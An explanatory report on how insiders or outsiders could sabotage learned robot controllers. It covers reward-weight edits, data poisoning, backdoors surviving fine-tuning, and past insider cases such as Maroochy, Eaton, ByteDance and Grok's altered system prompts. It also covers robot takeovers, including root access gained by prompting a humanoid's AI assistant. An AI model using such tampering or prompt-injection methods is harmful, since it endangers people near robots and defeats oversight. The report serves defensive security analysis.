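# Insider sabotage of learned robot controllers and the power of one person to alter their code

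## How is a learned robot controller made, and who can change it?

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Programmers used to write all of it by hand, and still do for many factory arms. A *learned controller* does the same job with a trained model. Engineers supply data, a simulator or both, and an optimisation algorithm works out the numbers, called *weights*, that produce the movement.

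An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, from an intern to the chief executive. An insider who wanted robots to misbehave could alter the code, data or weights behind their controller, possibly without breaking into anything. No case of this has become public. The evidence on the risk comes from laboratory experiments on robots, from other kinds of AI system and from ordinary software, and a finding from one of these may not apply to the others.

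### From sensor readings to joint angles

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, describes how a conventional factory robot works. A programmer writes commands such as "turn this axis 30 degrees to the left", and the controller converts them into inputs for the motors. A colleague who reads the program can predict what the arm will do.

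A learned controller is a function from observations to actions rather than such a list of commands. Roboticists call this function a *policy* and write it as π(a | o), the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete example, a walking controller for the Booster T1 humanoid, whose manufacturer employs some of the paper's authors. Each observation is a list of 72 numbers: the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and the commanded speed (three numbers each), the angles and speeds of 21 joints, and the controller's own previous output. The controller uses arithmetic on its weights to turn the ten most recent lists into 21 numbers. No line in the weights file corresponds to a rule such as "keep the feet apart". The software multiplies the 21 numbers by 0.25 and adds them to the robot's standing posture to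 get a target angle for every joint. It repeats the calculation every 0.02 seconds.

Controllers for arms and hands often take more inputs. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) receives camera images, a written or spoken instruction and usually the joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of future actions. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion weights, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works.

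### Three ways to train one

Walking controllers mostly come from *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error in a simulator. After each step, code called the reward function gives the simulated robot a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller's weights to raise the expected total score. The Booster T1 controller trained in 4,096 simulated worlds at once. Its task reward is a sum of 19 terms, each multiplied by a reward weight that an engineer chose and typed in. Matching the commanded forward speed has a weight of 3, pushing a joint past its limit has a weight of −20, and ending an attempt early has a weight of −200.

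In *imitation learning*, an operator steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images and joint movements. Training then fits a model that reproduces the operator's actions. Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, a tutorial from the company that hosts much of the world's shared AI software, teaches beginners to record demonstrations, train a model and evaluate it on a task like putting a toy brick in a bin. Fifty demonstrations have been enough for some fine two-handed skills. The two methods can also be combined. Chen and colleagues trained a second network to score how closely the simulated robot's motion resembled a library of approved motion clips, and included that score in the reward.

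The third route is *fine-tuning* a *base model*. A developer takes a model that already connects images and language, trains it on a lot of robot data (about 10,000 hours for a VLA called π0), and releases the result. Users then train it a little further on their own robot. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, published the weights and expects most users to fine-tune them with small to medium amounts of data. Kadam and Parsa call such fine-tuning the default. They also describe a newer practice in which the model keeps learning from robots' own attempts at the job, which adds training data after release.

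Fine-tuning divides the work between organisations that may have no contact with each other. A warehouse operator who adapts a base model inherits billions of weights from people they don't know, and further training on clean data does not reliably remove what those people put there. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted behaviour in base models, and it survived this training.

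### The stages, and who can write to them

The team built the Booster T1 controller from files of recorded human motion. They repaired the clips, mapped them to the robot's body and threw out those with sliding feet or overloaded joints. Each remaining file has a number that sets how much it counts in training. The team then measured the robot's real motors and wrote their limits into the simulator, such as 60 newton-metres of torque at the knee. They randomly varied floor friction, trunk mass and other properties so that the controller would tolerate small differences between the simulation and the real world. After training, they exported the controller and ran it in a second simulator and then a third before running it on the robot at up to 2 metres per second.

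The finished model may run on the robot or on a separate computer. In the *ADAPT* (2026) experiments, a laptop connected by a network cable read a humanoid's sensors and sent back joint targets. Many VLAs are too large for the robot's own computer and run on a separate machine, sometimes in a data centre, so whoever administers that machine can replace the controller without touching the robot. A company with many deployed robots would normally send them new weights from an update server, as phone makers send new software.

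A learned controller has ordinary settings around the model. *EmoBipedNav* (Zhu, Raju and colleagues, 2025), a study of a two-legged robot walking among pedestrians, includes a maximum speed and a maximum change of heading in its definition of the robot's actions. Some robots also have a separate safety controller that can slow or stop them whatever the main controller commands.

The table lists these stages and, in its second column, who typically handles each one. No survey has measured this division of labour for learned controllers, and in a small company one engineer may handle most of the stages.

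| Stage | Who normally has write access | What kind of change is possible | Would someone reading the code see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator and reward code | Robot-learning engineers | Different physics; a different weight on a reward term | Yes, but the effect appears only after training |
| Demonstrations | Remote operators, data staff, outside contributors to shared datasets | Adding, deleting or relabelling examples | No; the code stays the same, and someone would have to go through the recordings |
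| Training scripts | Machine-learning engineers | Which data count, and how much; which version of the model to keep | Yes, though it looks like routine tuning |
| Weights file | A few engineers with access to the model store; the base model's supplier | Extra training; swapping one file for another | No; a comparison shows that the numbers differ, not what the difference does |
| Deployment settings and speed limits | Robot software engineers, installers, sometimes the customer | A higher limit; a different scaling of the outputs | Yes, and the effect is immediate |
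| Update server | Release and fleet-operations staff | Which robots receive which version | No; only release records would show it |
| The robot itself | Operators, technicians, contractors | Replacing files or settings on one machine | Only by inspecting that machine |

Demonstrations are the stage most open to outsiders. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes datasets that users stream from a public hub. SmolVLA, a small VLA, learned from 22,900 episodes in 481 datasets that community members contributed. With datasets like these, someone outside the company could carry out *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its owner did not intend.

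The training scripts also contain less noticeable choices, such as how much weight each dataset gets. The developers of π0 weighted each dataset by its size raised to the power 0.43, so a dataset 100 times larger than another counts only about 7 times as much. With an exponent of 1, it would count 100 times as much. Kadam and Parsa report that developers usually set such mixtures by rule of thumb, so a reviewer has no correct value to compare an edit against. People outside the company can check even less, since only 16 of the 43 works on robot manipulation in the survey gave a single count of the robot episodes they used.

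The nearest figures on how tightly organisations guard learned robot controllers come from hand-programmed industrial robots. Quarta and colleagues sent questions to 50 specialists in 2017 and got 20 replies. Of those who answered, 28% enforced no access control on the robot's controller and 60% had customised its safety measures. In many cases, employees were not accountable for changes to the robot's program. A survey this small and nine years old cannot describe a humanoid company today, but it does show that altering safety settings was part of normal work for these users.

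### Why a short edit can matter

Suppose a delivery robot's reward is its task gain minus *w* times a penalty for passing close to people:

reward = gain − *w* × penalty

Suppose a shortcut through a group of people saves time worth 1 and incurs a penalty of 2, which is multiplied by a weight *w*. Going round them scores 0. With *w* = 1 the shortcut scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the robot learns to avoid it. With *w* = 0.1 it scores 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, and the robot learns to take it. The preferred route changes at *w* = 0.5. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.6 would therefore leave the robot going round the group, while a smaller cut, from 0.6 to 0.4, would make it take the shortcut.

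Actual reward functions have this form, with more terms. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot crossing a crowd gets 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision. It also loses points for each step it spends within 25 centimetres of a person, and the penalty grows as it gets closer, reaching 2 points per step at 5 centimetres.

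Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) measured the effect of such a term in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*. They trained two kinds of navigation network with and without a term for people's personal space and tested them in simulation. In a crowded corridor, the first network's closest approach to a person on successful trips averaged 0.16 metres without the term and 0.67 metres with it. It reached its goal about as often either way, in 72% of trips without the term and 74% with it, so a tester who counted only arrivals would have seen almost nothing wrong. The count would have revealed a problem in the second network, which reached its goal in 60% of trips without the term and 80% with it. Raising the term's weight made the robots keep more distance, but a very high weight made them so cautious that they reached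 their goals less often.

The reward function is used only during training and is not part of the shipped controller. An inspector who examined a finished robot would find weights that lead it close to people, but not the number that caused this. Reading the code in time would help only partly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, in a domain as complex as driving, people cannot practically verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. The reliable way to learn what an edit does is to train with it and measure the result, which took under three hours per run in the corridor study and takes far longer for a large model.

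### Sabotage that degrades, sabotage that hides, and honest error

A saboteur could make the controller worse, so that it drops more parts or walks too close to people. This fault is always present, so ordinary testing can catch it if testers measure the right quantity.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, the *trigger*, such as a word or an object in view. It is harder to catch because the controller performs normally in every test that doesn't include the trigger. Researchers have trained backdoors into robot controllers in the laboratory.

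Honest mistakes are common and can produce much the same symptoms as deliberate degradation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found several recurring flaws, presumably none of them sabotage. Trained models also fail without anyone tampering with them. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores break down after small changes to the scene. An odd failure that appears only in certain surroundings may therefore look like a backdoor without being one.

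A misbehaving robot is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and a saboteur can easily offer a plausible excuse. An engineer who cuts *w* from 1 to 0.1 can say that the robot kept freezing in crowds. This may well be true, because too high a weight does hold robots back. Telling malice from error depends on records of who changed what, when, and for what stated reason.

### The employee, the intruder and the person at the top

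An employee can usually change only a few of the stages in the table, but makes up for this by knowing which edits pass as routine and which tests a new version has to pass. Quarta and colleagues considered an insider the most likely attacker wherever an attack needs physical access to the robot, and they counted operators, technicians and contractors among the people who have that access.

An intruder with stolen access works through somebody else's account or computer. The intruder can do whatever that person could do, and the logs record that person's name. Quarta and colleagues assumed that attackers working for a state could remotely gain an insider's access and knowledge. The results for the robot's owner may be identical to those of an employee's sabotage, but the remedy differs, because better account security stops an intruder and does little about a trusted colleague.

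A founder or chief executive may have no write access and not know which file holds the reward, but can still order an engineer to change it. The order might come with a sensible commercial reason, such as customers complaining that the robots are slow, and the engineer who carries it out need not know of any other purpose. Every approval in the record would then be genuine. An executive can also decide who reviews the change, shorten the testing or have the access rules rewritten, and an engineer who objects may risk losing their job.

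## What have lone insiders done to software, AI training and machines?

The public case most similar to sabotage of a robot fleet happened in a sewage system. The others involved a car factory, company software, the training of AI models and a public chatbot. Courts have decided some of these cases, but the evidence for others is largely an employer's account.

### Machinery: a sewage system and a car factory

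In early 2000 the council of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had a new control system for its 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each station ran the pumps, sent alarms to a central computer and received commands by radio. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. He asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January.

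*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reports from the court record that Boden had a pumping-station computer and a radio that belonged to his former employer, and a laptop with the contractor's configuration software. On at least 46 trips, he sent commands from his car that appeared to come from a genuine station on the network. The system had no security defences, so the other stations acted on them. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer.

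Mark Tripcony, the water service's operations coordinator, recalled in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that staff first suspected a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software. The contractor reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first faults to late January and notes that the system kept no logs, so the engineers had little idea what was happening. They added a logging program in February and confirmed on 16 March, about seven weeks after the trouble began, that a person was causing the faults.

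An engineer called Yager did much of the investigating. The corrupting messages seemed to come from station 14, but he went there and found it working properly. He gave the real station a new number, so any later message from "14" had to be false. The intruder then switched to another number. On 26 March a station overflowed, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran through a residential area into a tidal canal. Four weeks later an intruder using station 4's number disabled the alarms at four stations. Police, who were already watching Boden, stopped his car that night and found the radio, the laptop and a pumping-station computer set to number 4.

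The council spent A$176,000 fixing the problems, and the contractor spent more than A$500,000. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

At his trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the messages. Engineers testified that the similar messages he pointed to came from maintenance workers trying to repair the damage. The jury convicted him on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss list his appeal as rejected, but the case database Queensland Judgments shows that the appeal court set aside six convictions in May 2002 and left his sentence unchanged. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

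Boden had never worked for the council and had left the contractor by the time of the attacks, but he still had the equipment and detailed knowledge of the system that he needed. Former installers of a robot fleet could be in the same position if their equipment and passwords still worked. The technology Boden attacked was simpler than a learned controller, though. Each message was a specific instruction to a pump, so engineers could read what he had ordered once they had logs.

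The Tesla case shows how loosely people use the word "sabotage". Late on 17 June 2018 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, emailed all employees that one of them had done "quick extensive and damaging sabotage to our operations". He wrote that the man had changed the code of the manufacturing operating system, which Tesla uses to track production, and had sent sensitive data to outsiders. The business site Verdict also reported allegations that the man had used false usernames and acted because Tesla had not promoted him.

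The employee was Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's factory in Nevada. He said he was a whistleblower and that Tesla had maliciously labelled him a saboteur. Tesla sued him three days after the email. According to MSSP Alert, the complaint accused him of writing code to break into the manufacturing system and sending out several gigabytes of confidential data.

In *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (September 2020), the US District Court for the District of Nevada set out the undisputed facts. Tripp ran queries in Tesla's software, took photographs inside the factory and sent files to his personal accounts. He gave information to a reporter, who published articles about wasted material and about new factory robots that didn't work yet. Tesla's investigators identified him from the manufacturing system's audit logs. None of these undisputed acts altered the factory's software.

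In the same order, the judge rejected Tesla's theory that the leak had wiped $167 million off its market value. She let Tesla pursue a claim that Tripp's use of its data broke a computer-crimes law, according to Reuters' *Judge narrows Tesla lawsuit against former employee, dismisses defamation counterclaim*. She also dismissed Tripp's defamation claim, holding that he could not show malice and that none of the four statements he challenged was false. Those statements included Musk's email, so the ruling favours Tesla's account, but she made it without a trial.

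The two sides settled that November. Tripp agreed to pay $400,000, on top of a $25,000 penalty for an earlier disclosure. According to Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, he did not contest that he had broken trade-secret and computer-crimes laws and his employment agreement. Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*, calls this an admission and mentions only trade secrets and confidentiality. The leak is established, but Tripp does not admit to changing factory code in either account, and no trial tested that allegation.

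### Ordinary software: planted code and missing checks

Davis Lu was a software developer at Eaton, a power management company. According to the US Department of Justice's account in ITPro's *‘Insiders don’t need to break in’*, he grew disgruntled after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. He planted code that crashed systems, deleted colleagues' user profiles and ran endless loops that stopped people from logging in. He also wrote a "kill switch" to shut down systems if Eaton dismissed him, and it worked when the company did so in 2019.

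Staff found the code while investigating the crashes. They traced it to a device using Lu's user ID and to a server that only he and other developers could access. His search history showed that he had looked up ways to hide processes and delete files covertly. He admitted to writing the loops, and a court convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carried up to 10 years in prison.

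Lu resembled earlier saboteurs in many ways. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in American infrastructure organisations between 1996 and 2002. The US Secret Service ran the study jointly with CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers read investigators' files and court records, interviewed people who handled the cases, and traced each incident back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

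A particular event, most often a dismissal, prompted 92% of the insiders to act, and 84% acted at least partly out of revenge. In 31% of cases someone else, usually a colleague, knew something about the insider's plans or actions. Most of the insiders (80%) had already attracted attention at work, for instance by arguing with colleagues or turning up late. This last figure is of limited use to employers because Keeney and colleagues studied only people who had committed sabotage, and so could not measure how many harmless employees also argue and turn up late.

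Only 43% of the insiders still had authorised access when they attacked. In 26% of cases, the employer had failed to disable a departed worker's access. Ending access on a worker's last day would have stopped some of these people, but not someone like Lu, who had planted his code before he left.

In 71% of cases, people outside the security team, including customers, detected the incident, typically because data looked wrong or a system had stopped working. Logs then helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases, even though most of the insiders had tried to hide who they were or what they had done.

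In CERT's later paper, *Spotlight On*, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) reviewed more than 200 insider cases and found 15 in which the insider had used programming techniques, the method that matters most for robot controllers. Only two of the 15 worked as programmers. The rest included system administrators, managers, students and a salesman. Ten wanted revenge and four wanted money. Six used a *logic bomb*, a backdoor in ordinary software that does nothing until a chosen date or event triggers it and then causes damage.

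Some insiders changed only one or two lines of code. A manager at a state agency disabled a line that notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain function, then committed fraud undetected for more than two years. A programmer added two lines to his employer's main product that began inserting stray letters into customers' communications five months after he left. He had submitted the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so anyone relying on a log alone would have blamed the boss.

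Other saboteurs used ordinary company systems to do damage on a large scale. An administrator unhappy with his bonus wrote code that deleted 10 billion files and took down more than 2,000 servers, and he sent it out through the company's standard method for distributing software. A robot maker's update server also distributes software, so an insider who controlled it could reach many machines in the same way.

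Another administrator, who feared layoffs, set code to wipe more than 70 servers on his next birthday. He kept his job but left the code in place. A programming error stopped it from running, and he allegedly fixed the error and reset the code for his following birthday. A colleague investigating a system error found the code a few months before it was due to run.

Cappelli and colleagues' main finding is that in all 15 cases, change controls might have revealed the insider's changes before release. Change controls are procedures that record every change to a system and block unapproved ones. Some of the organisations already had tools that logged changes, but either the tools let people release software without a trusted second person's approval, or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes. Both CERT papers recommend a *two-person rule*, which requires a second person for critical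 changes. Many software teams now apply this rule through code review.

Experts made this judgement after the event, when they already knew what to look for, and they worded it cautiously. It also concerns changes that a colleague could have read. Someone who saw that a line notifying the security office had been removed would have had an obvious reason to ask why. A reviewer given a new weights file, or a reward weight changed from 1 to 0.4, has much less evidence that something is wrong. Change controls would still record who made the edit and when.

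### AI training: deleted data and disputed tampering

Two cases from 2024, both in China, concern the data and code used to train AI models. Only one has led to a conviction.

In August 2026 the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline reported on a case that China's top prosecutors had recently made public (*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据*, 2026). It said an engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-made short dramas for a technology company in Beijing. In July and August 2024 his department told its staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers, because it would lose the right to use the old ones. Wang replied that he had received the message.

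On 3 September he logged in to the old servers, where his username and password still worked. He looked for his own department's folder and found nothing. He then tried to list the files of the AI games department, which shared the machines. When the system was slow to respond, he used full administrator rights to delete everything in that department's directory.

Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then it had destroyed 89 terabytes, including models the games department had developed for generating 3D objects and training material it had gathered over several years. Training stopped while the company worked to recover the data. In March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and 10 months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation. He appealed and lost.

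Wang consistently said that he had deleted the files because he thought nobody needed them. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance, Gao, run Gao's own models on the company's computing power. More than a month after the deletion, Wang told Gao that he didn't know whether his next job would offer such large training resources, and that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for Gao's model.

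The messages are good evidence that he was misusing the company's computers, but weaker evidence of what he believed about the files. His actions cast more doubt on his explanation, since he deleted another department's directory after failing to get a list of what was in it. But even by the prosecutors' account, he wanted storage space, not to ruin the games department's work. He deleted the files on purpose and either didn't consider the damage or didn't mind it. The company lost the same data whatever his motive, but the motive matters for prevention, because watching for employees with a grudge would probably have missed him, while closing his old account would have stopped him.

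The second case is closer to what a saboteur of robot controllers might do, but the evidence is weaker. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian, alleging that he had tampered with code in an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. According to the technology site TechNode, the company said he did it because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and reported him to his university. He repeatedly denied involvement.

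ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to rumours, it had lost millions of dollars and the tampering involved more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training. The company called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its official projects and other business were unaffected, Mo and Goh reported for Reuters. ByteDance had reasons to play down the incident in public and to stress the damage in court, so its statements are poor evidence of how much it lost. The tampering itself is alleged in a civil suit, and the accused man denies it.

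If the allegation is true, an intern interfered over two months with a training project at one of the world's largest technology companies. The reported harm was wasted computing power and lost research time. Nobody has alleged that he made a model learn a hidden behaviour, which would be different and harder to do.

### Deployed AI: two edits to Grok's instructions

An insider can also alter an AI system after training, without changing its weights. Chatbots receive a *system prompt*, a set of written instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. In 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, twice reported that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval.

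xAI let users read Grok's prompt, and in February 2025 some noticed that it included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he also said that Musk was not involved, that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should.

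The second change came less than three months later. According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began telling users about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI said the next day that the change had violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for prompts.

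xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, VentureBeat reported. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The checks are the most important of these measures, because publication and monitoring only work once a bad instruction is in use.

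xAI did not say who had made the May edit, why, or how it got past review. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but this is no evidence, since a chatbot has no independent knowledge of what happens inside the company. An order from a manager or owner would be a different matter from an employee acting alone, and nothing xAI published would let an outsider rule it out.

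Cappelli and colleagues blamed missing controls and unread logs in the CERT finding, but in the May incident xAI had a review process and someone bypassed it. A review process that one person can bypass is not a two-person rule. Both edits came to light quickly because the prompt is ordinary text and millions of people could see its effects. Far fewer people would see the effects of an edit to a robot in a closed warehouse, and the robot's weights are not readable text.

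### The cases compared

| Case | Access | What changed | How it came to light | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Former contractor with stolen equipment | Pump commands, settings and alarms | New logging; about seven weeks after the first faults | 800,000 litres of sewage; over A$676,000 in costs | Convicted; 24 of 30 counts stood after appeal |
| Tesla, 2018 | Current employee | Data leaked; code changes alleged | Audit logs, about 10 days after the first article | Court rejected a $167 million claim | Settled for $400,000; tampering never tried |
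| Eaton, 2019 | Current developer | Damaging code and a kill switch | Staff investigating crashes | Crashes, lockouts, deleted profiles | Convicted in 2025 |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern | Training code, allegedly | Alleged acts in June and July; dismissal in August | 8 million yuan claimed | Civil suit; intern denies it |
| Beijing, 2024 | Employee whose old account still worked | 89 terabytes deleted | Maintenance staff, after 17 hours | Training stopped; 204,000 yuan in compensation | Convicted; appeal failed |
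| Grok, February 2025 | Employee who could edit the prompt | An instruction to ignore certain sources | Users read the prompt | Slanted answers until xAI reversed it | xAI blamed an unnamed employee |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown; bypassed review | An instruction on a political topic | Users saw odd replies within about a day | Irrelevant political replies | xAI named nobody |

Few of these people needed unusual skill. They relied on working passwords, familiar tools and knowledge of the system, and Keeney and colleagues found that 61% of their insiders had used only simple methods. How long a change lasted depended more on how visible its effects were than on skill. Grok's strange replies exposed the May edit within about a day, while the state agency manager benefited for over two years from a missing line of code that only kept a warning from being sent. Lowering a robot's penalty for passing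 close to people would also be hard to notice, at least until somebody measured the distances.

These cases are weak evidence of how common insider sabotage is. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warned that this sample might not be representative. Companies may not report sabotage because they fear bad publicity, lack evidence or consider the damage too small to prosecute. Damian Garcia, a security consultant, told ITPro that such incidents happen more often than most people realise. He sells advice on preventing them, but his explanation, that organisations don't like to admit to an internal problem, matches the reasons Keeney and colleagues give.

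The known cases also overrepresent sabotage that breaks things. Suppose 100 insiders crash their employers' systems and another 100 make a product slightly worse, and the employers catch 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Crashes would then make up 90% of the known cases but only half of the sabotage. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the direction of the error is fairly clear, because most of the incidents that Keeney and colleagues studied were discovered only when something visibly went wrong.

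Counting cases at AI companies would not fix this, partly because many insider cases there are not about sabotage. In October 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over alleged eavesdropping with a recorder hidden in a conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*.

None of the cases involved a learned robot controller. Boden used explicit commands to move real machinery, and the ByteDance intern allegedly interfered with the training of a model that did not control a machine. To sabotage a learned controller, an insider would have to change what a model learns so that a machine later moves in a harmful way, and would also need to predict how the change would affect the robot.

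## Can an outsider gain a developer's control over robots?

An outsider can gain a developer's control over a single robot, and some flaws expose every robot of the same model. Security researchers have taken over a factory arm and several kinds of walking robot using only mistakes in the robots' software. By contrast, Boden relied on stolen equipment and Lu on his job to send commands that a machine accepted as legitimate.

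The researchers who took over these robots gained control of the computer that runs each one. An intruder with that control can give the robot orders and switch off or replace its learned controller. It takes more work to alter the controller so that the robot still walks or grips normally but has learned something its owner did not intend, and the researchers did not do this.

### A factory arm

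Quarta and colleagues, whose survey showed how loosely some factories guard their robots, also attacked a caged ABB robot arm in 2017, using a set-up that cost about $75,000. They assumed an attacker who could reach the arm's controller over a network but had no valid username or password.

The attacker did not need inside knowledge either. The team learned most of what they needed from free technical documents, and ABB offered the controller's software for download. An attacker could practise on a used arm with the same type of controller, sold online for $25,000 to $35,500. Several flaws then gave the team complete control. Some of these flaws were passwords that were built into the software and were the same on every device of that model.

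Quarta and colleagues set three requirements for a robot and tried to violate each one. The robot should sense and move accurately, it should keep people safe, and its control logic should not damage the machine.

For accuracy, they changed a number called a gain. The arm corrects each joint partly in proportion to its error:

correction = gain × error

They halved the gain for the first joint and told the arm to move in a straight line. The tip strayed less than 2 millimetres, an error that an onlooker would hardly notice but that could ruin a precisely machined part. A learned controller that outputs target angles, like the Booster T1's, also relies on the motors to follow them, so a similar edit could spoil the robot's movements without changing the controller's weights.

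To test the arm's safety, the researchers altered the software of the handheld panel used to operate it. The display showed that the motors were off and the arm was under manual control, but the motors were on and the arm could start a program by itself. An operator who trusted the display might have walked up to the arm.

The researchers did not complete the third attack, because it could have destroyed the arm. They loaded settings meant to drive the joints past their physical limits, but never started the motors. A technician who normally operated the arm looked at the files and agreed that they would be destructive. This expert prediction is weaker evidence than the results of the other two attacks.

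ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them. But owners often delay installing patches because an update can halt production or introduce new faults. A factory can protect an unpatched arm by keeping outsiders off its network, but 30% of the specialists in the survey had robots accessible from the internet. The team used public search services to find 28 exposed devices from five large manufacturers but, for ethical reasons, did not try to connect to them.

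### Robot dogs and humanoids from one maker

Much of the recent research concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is because researchers can afford Unitree's robots. The long list of flaws found in them is therefore poor evidence that other makers' robots are safer.

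In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. GCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, says the service gave complete remote control to the manufacturer and anyone else with the right digital key. All three versions of the robot included it, according to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*. The researchers called it a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the robot rather than a hidden behaviour.

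Even without the key, anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those that were online, as Axios reported in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). They could also drive any dog whose owner had never changed the default password. Unitree cancelled the key two days after it received the report, according to the advisory *CVE-2025-2894*.

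Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, UniPwn, that September. It affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, because all four share *firmware*, the software built into a device, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain *root access*, unrestricted administrator rights on the robot's computer. The firmware also contained fixed encryption keys. Once these became public, a stranger's device could pass as the owner's phone, and only new firmware on each robot could prevent this.

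The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help, but the code they published only made a robot restart. They had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

The same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) audited the G1 in *Cybersecurity AI* and found that, even when not under attack, it sent data from its sensors and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. This gave whoever ran the servers information about the robot, but did not itself give them control over its movements. The team also ran an AI agent on the robot that scouted other computer systems, including Unitree's own cloud service, and prepared to attack them.

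Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Another audit, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), gave it a B+, partly because one layer of encryption withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. Strong encryption of the G1's files was little protection against UniPwn, which let a stranger in as administrator through the robot's Wi-Fi set-up.

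Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao claimed, in the abstract of a talk for the German hackers' association CCC, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. If so, this attack has the widest reach of any of these findings, because the attacker could be in another country. They also gained root access through the robot's AI assistant by giving it instructions that its developers had not meant it to follow.

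An outsider could also gain control by altering a robot's firmware. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) examined the Go2 and found ten flaws, including unprotected connectors through which someone could copy all of its firmware and load an altered version. This requires physical access, so it would suit a technician or a thief better than a distant hacker. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a February entry in the US government's catalogue of security flaws, warned that an unauthorised person could alter a Unitree update and the robots would still accept it as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every model the company then sold. An outsider would still have to get the altered file onto a robot.

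### Spread from one humanoid to another

Olivier Laflamme tested the claim that one robot could infect the next. He had already published two flaws in the Go2, which *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes. In August 2026 he disclosed two more in the G1 EDU, a humanoid that costs about $20,000, under the name UniBLEed.

Each flaw gave him root access to the computer that controls the robot's motors, camera and speakers. To exploit one, he had to be on the same network as the robot; for the other, he had to be within Bluetooth range and have a free Unitree account. He reproduced the attacks on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian computer security magazine Хакер.

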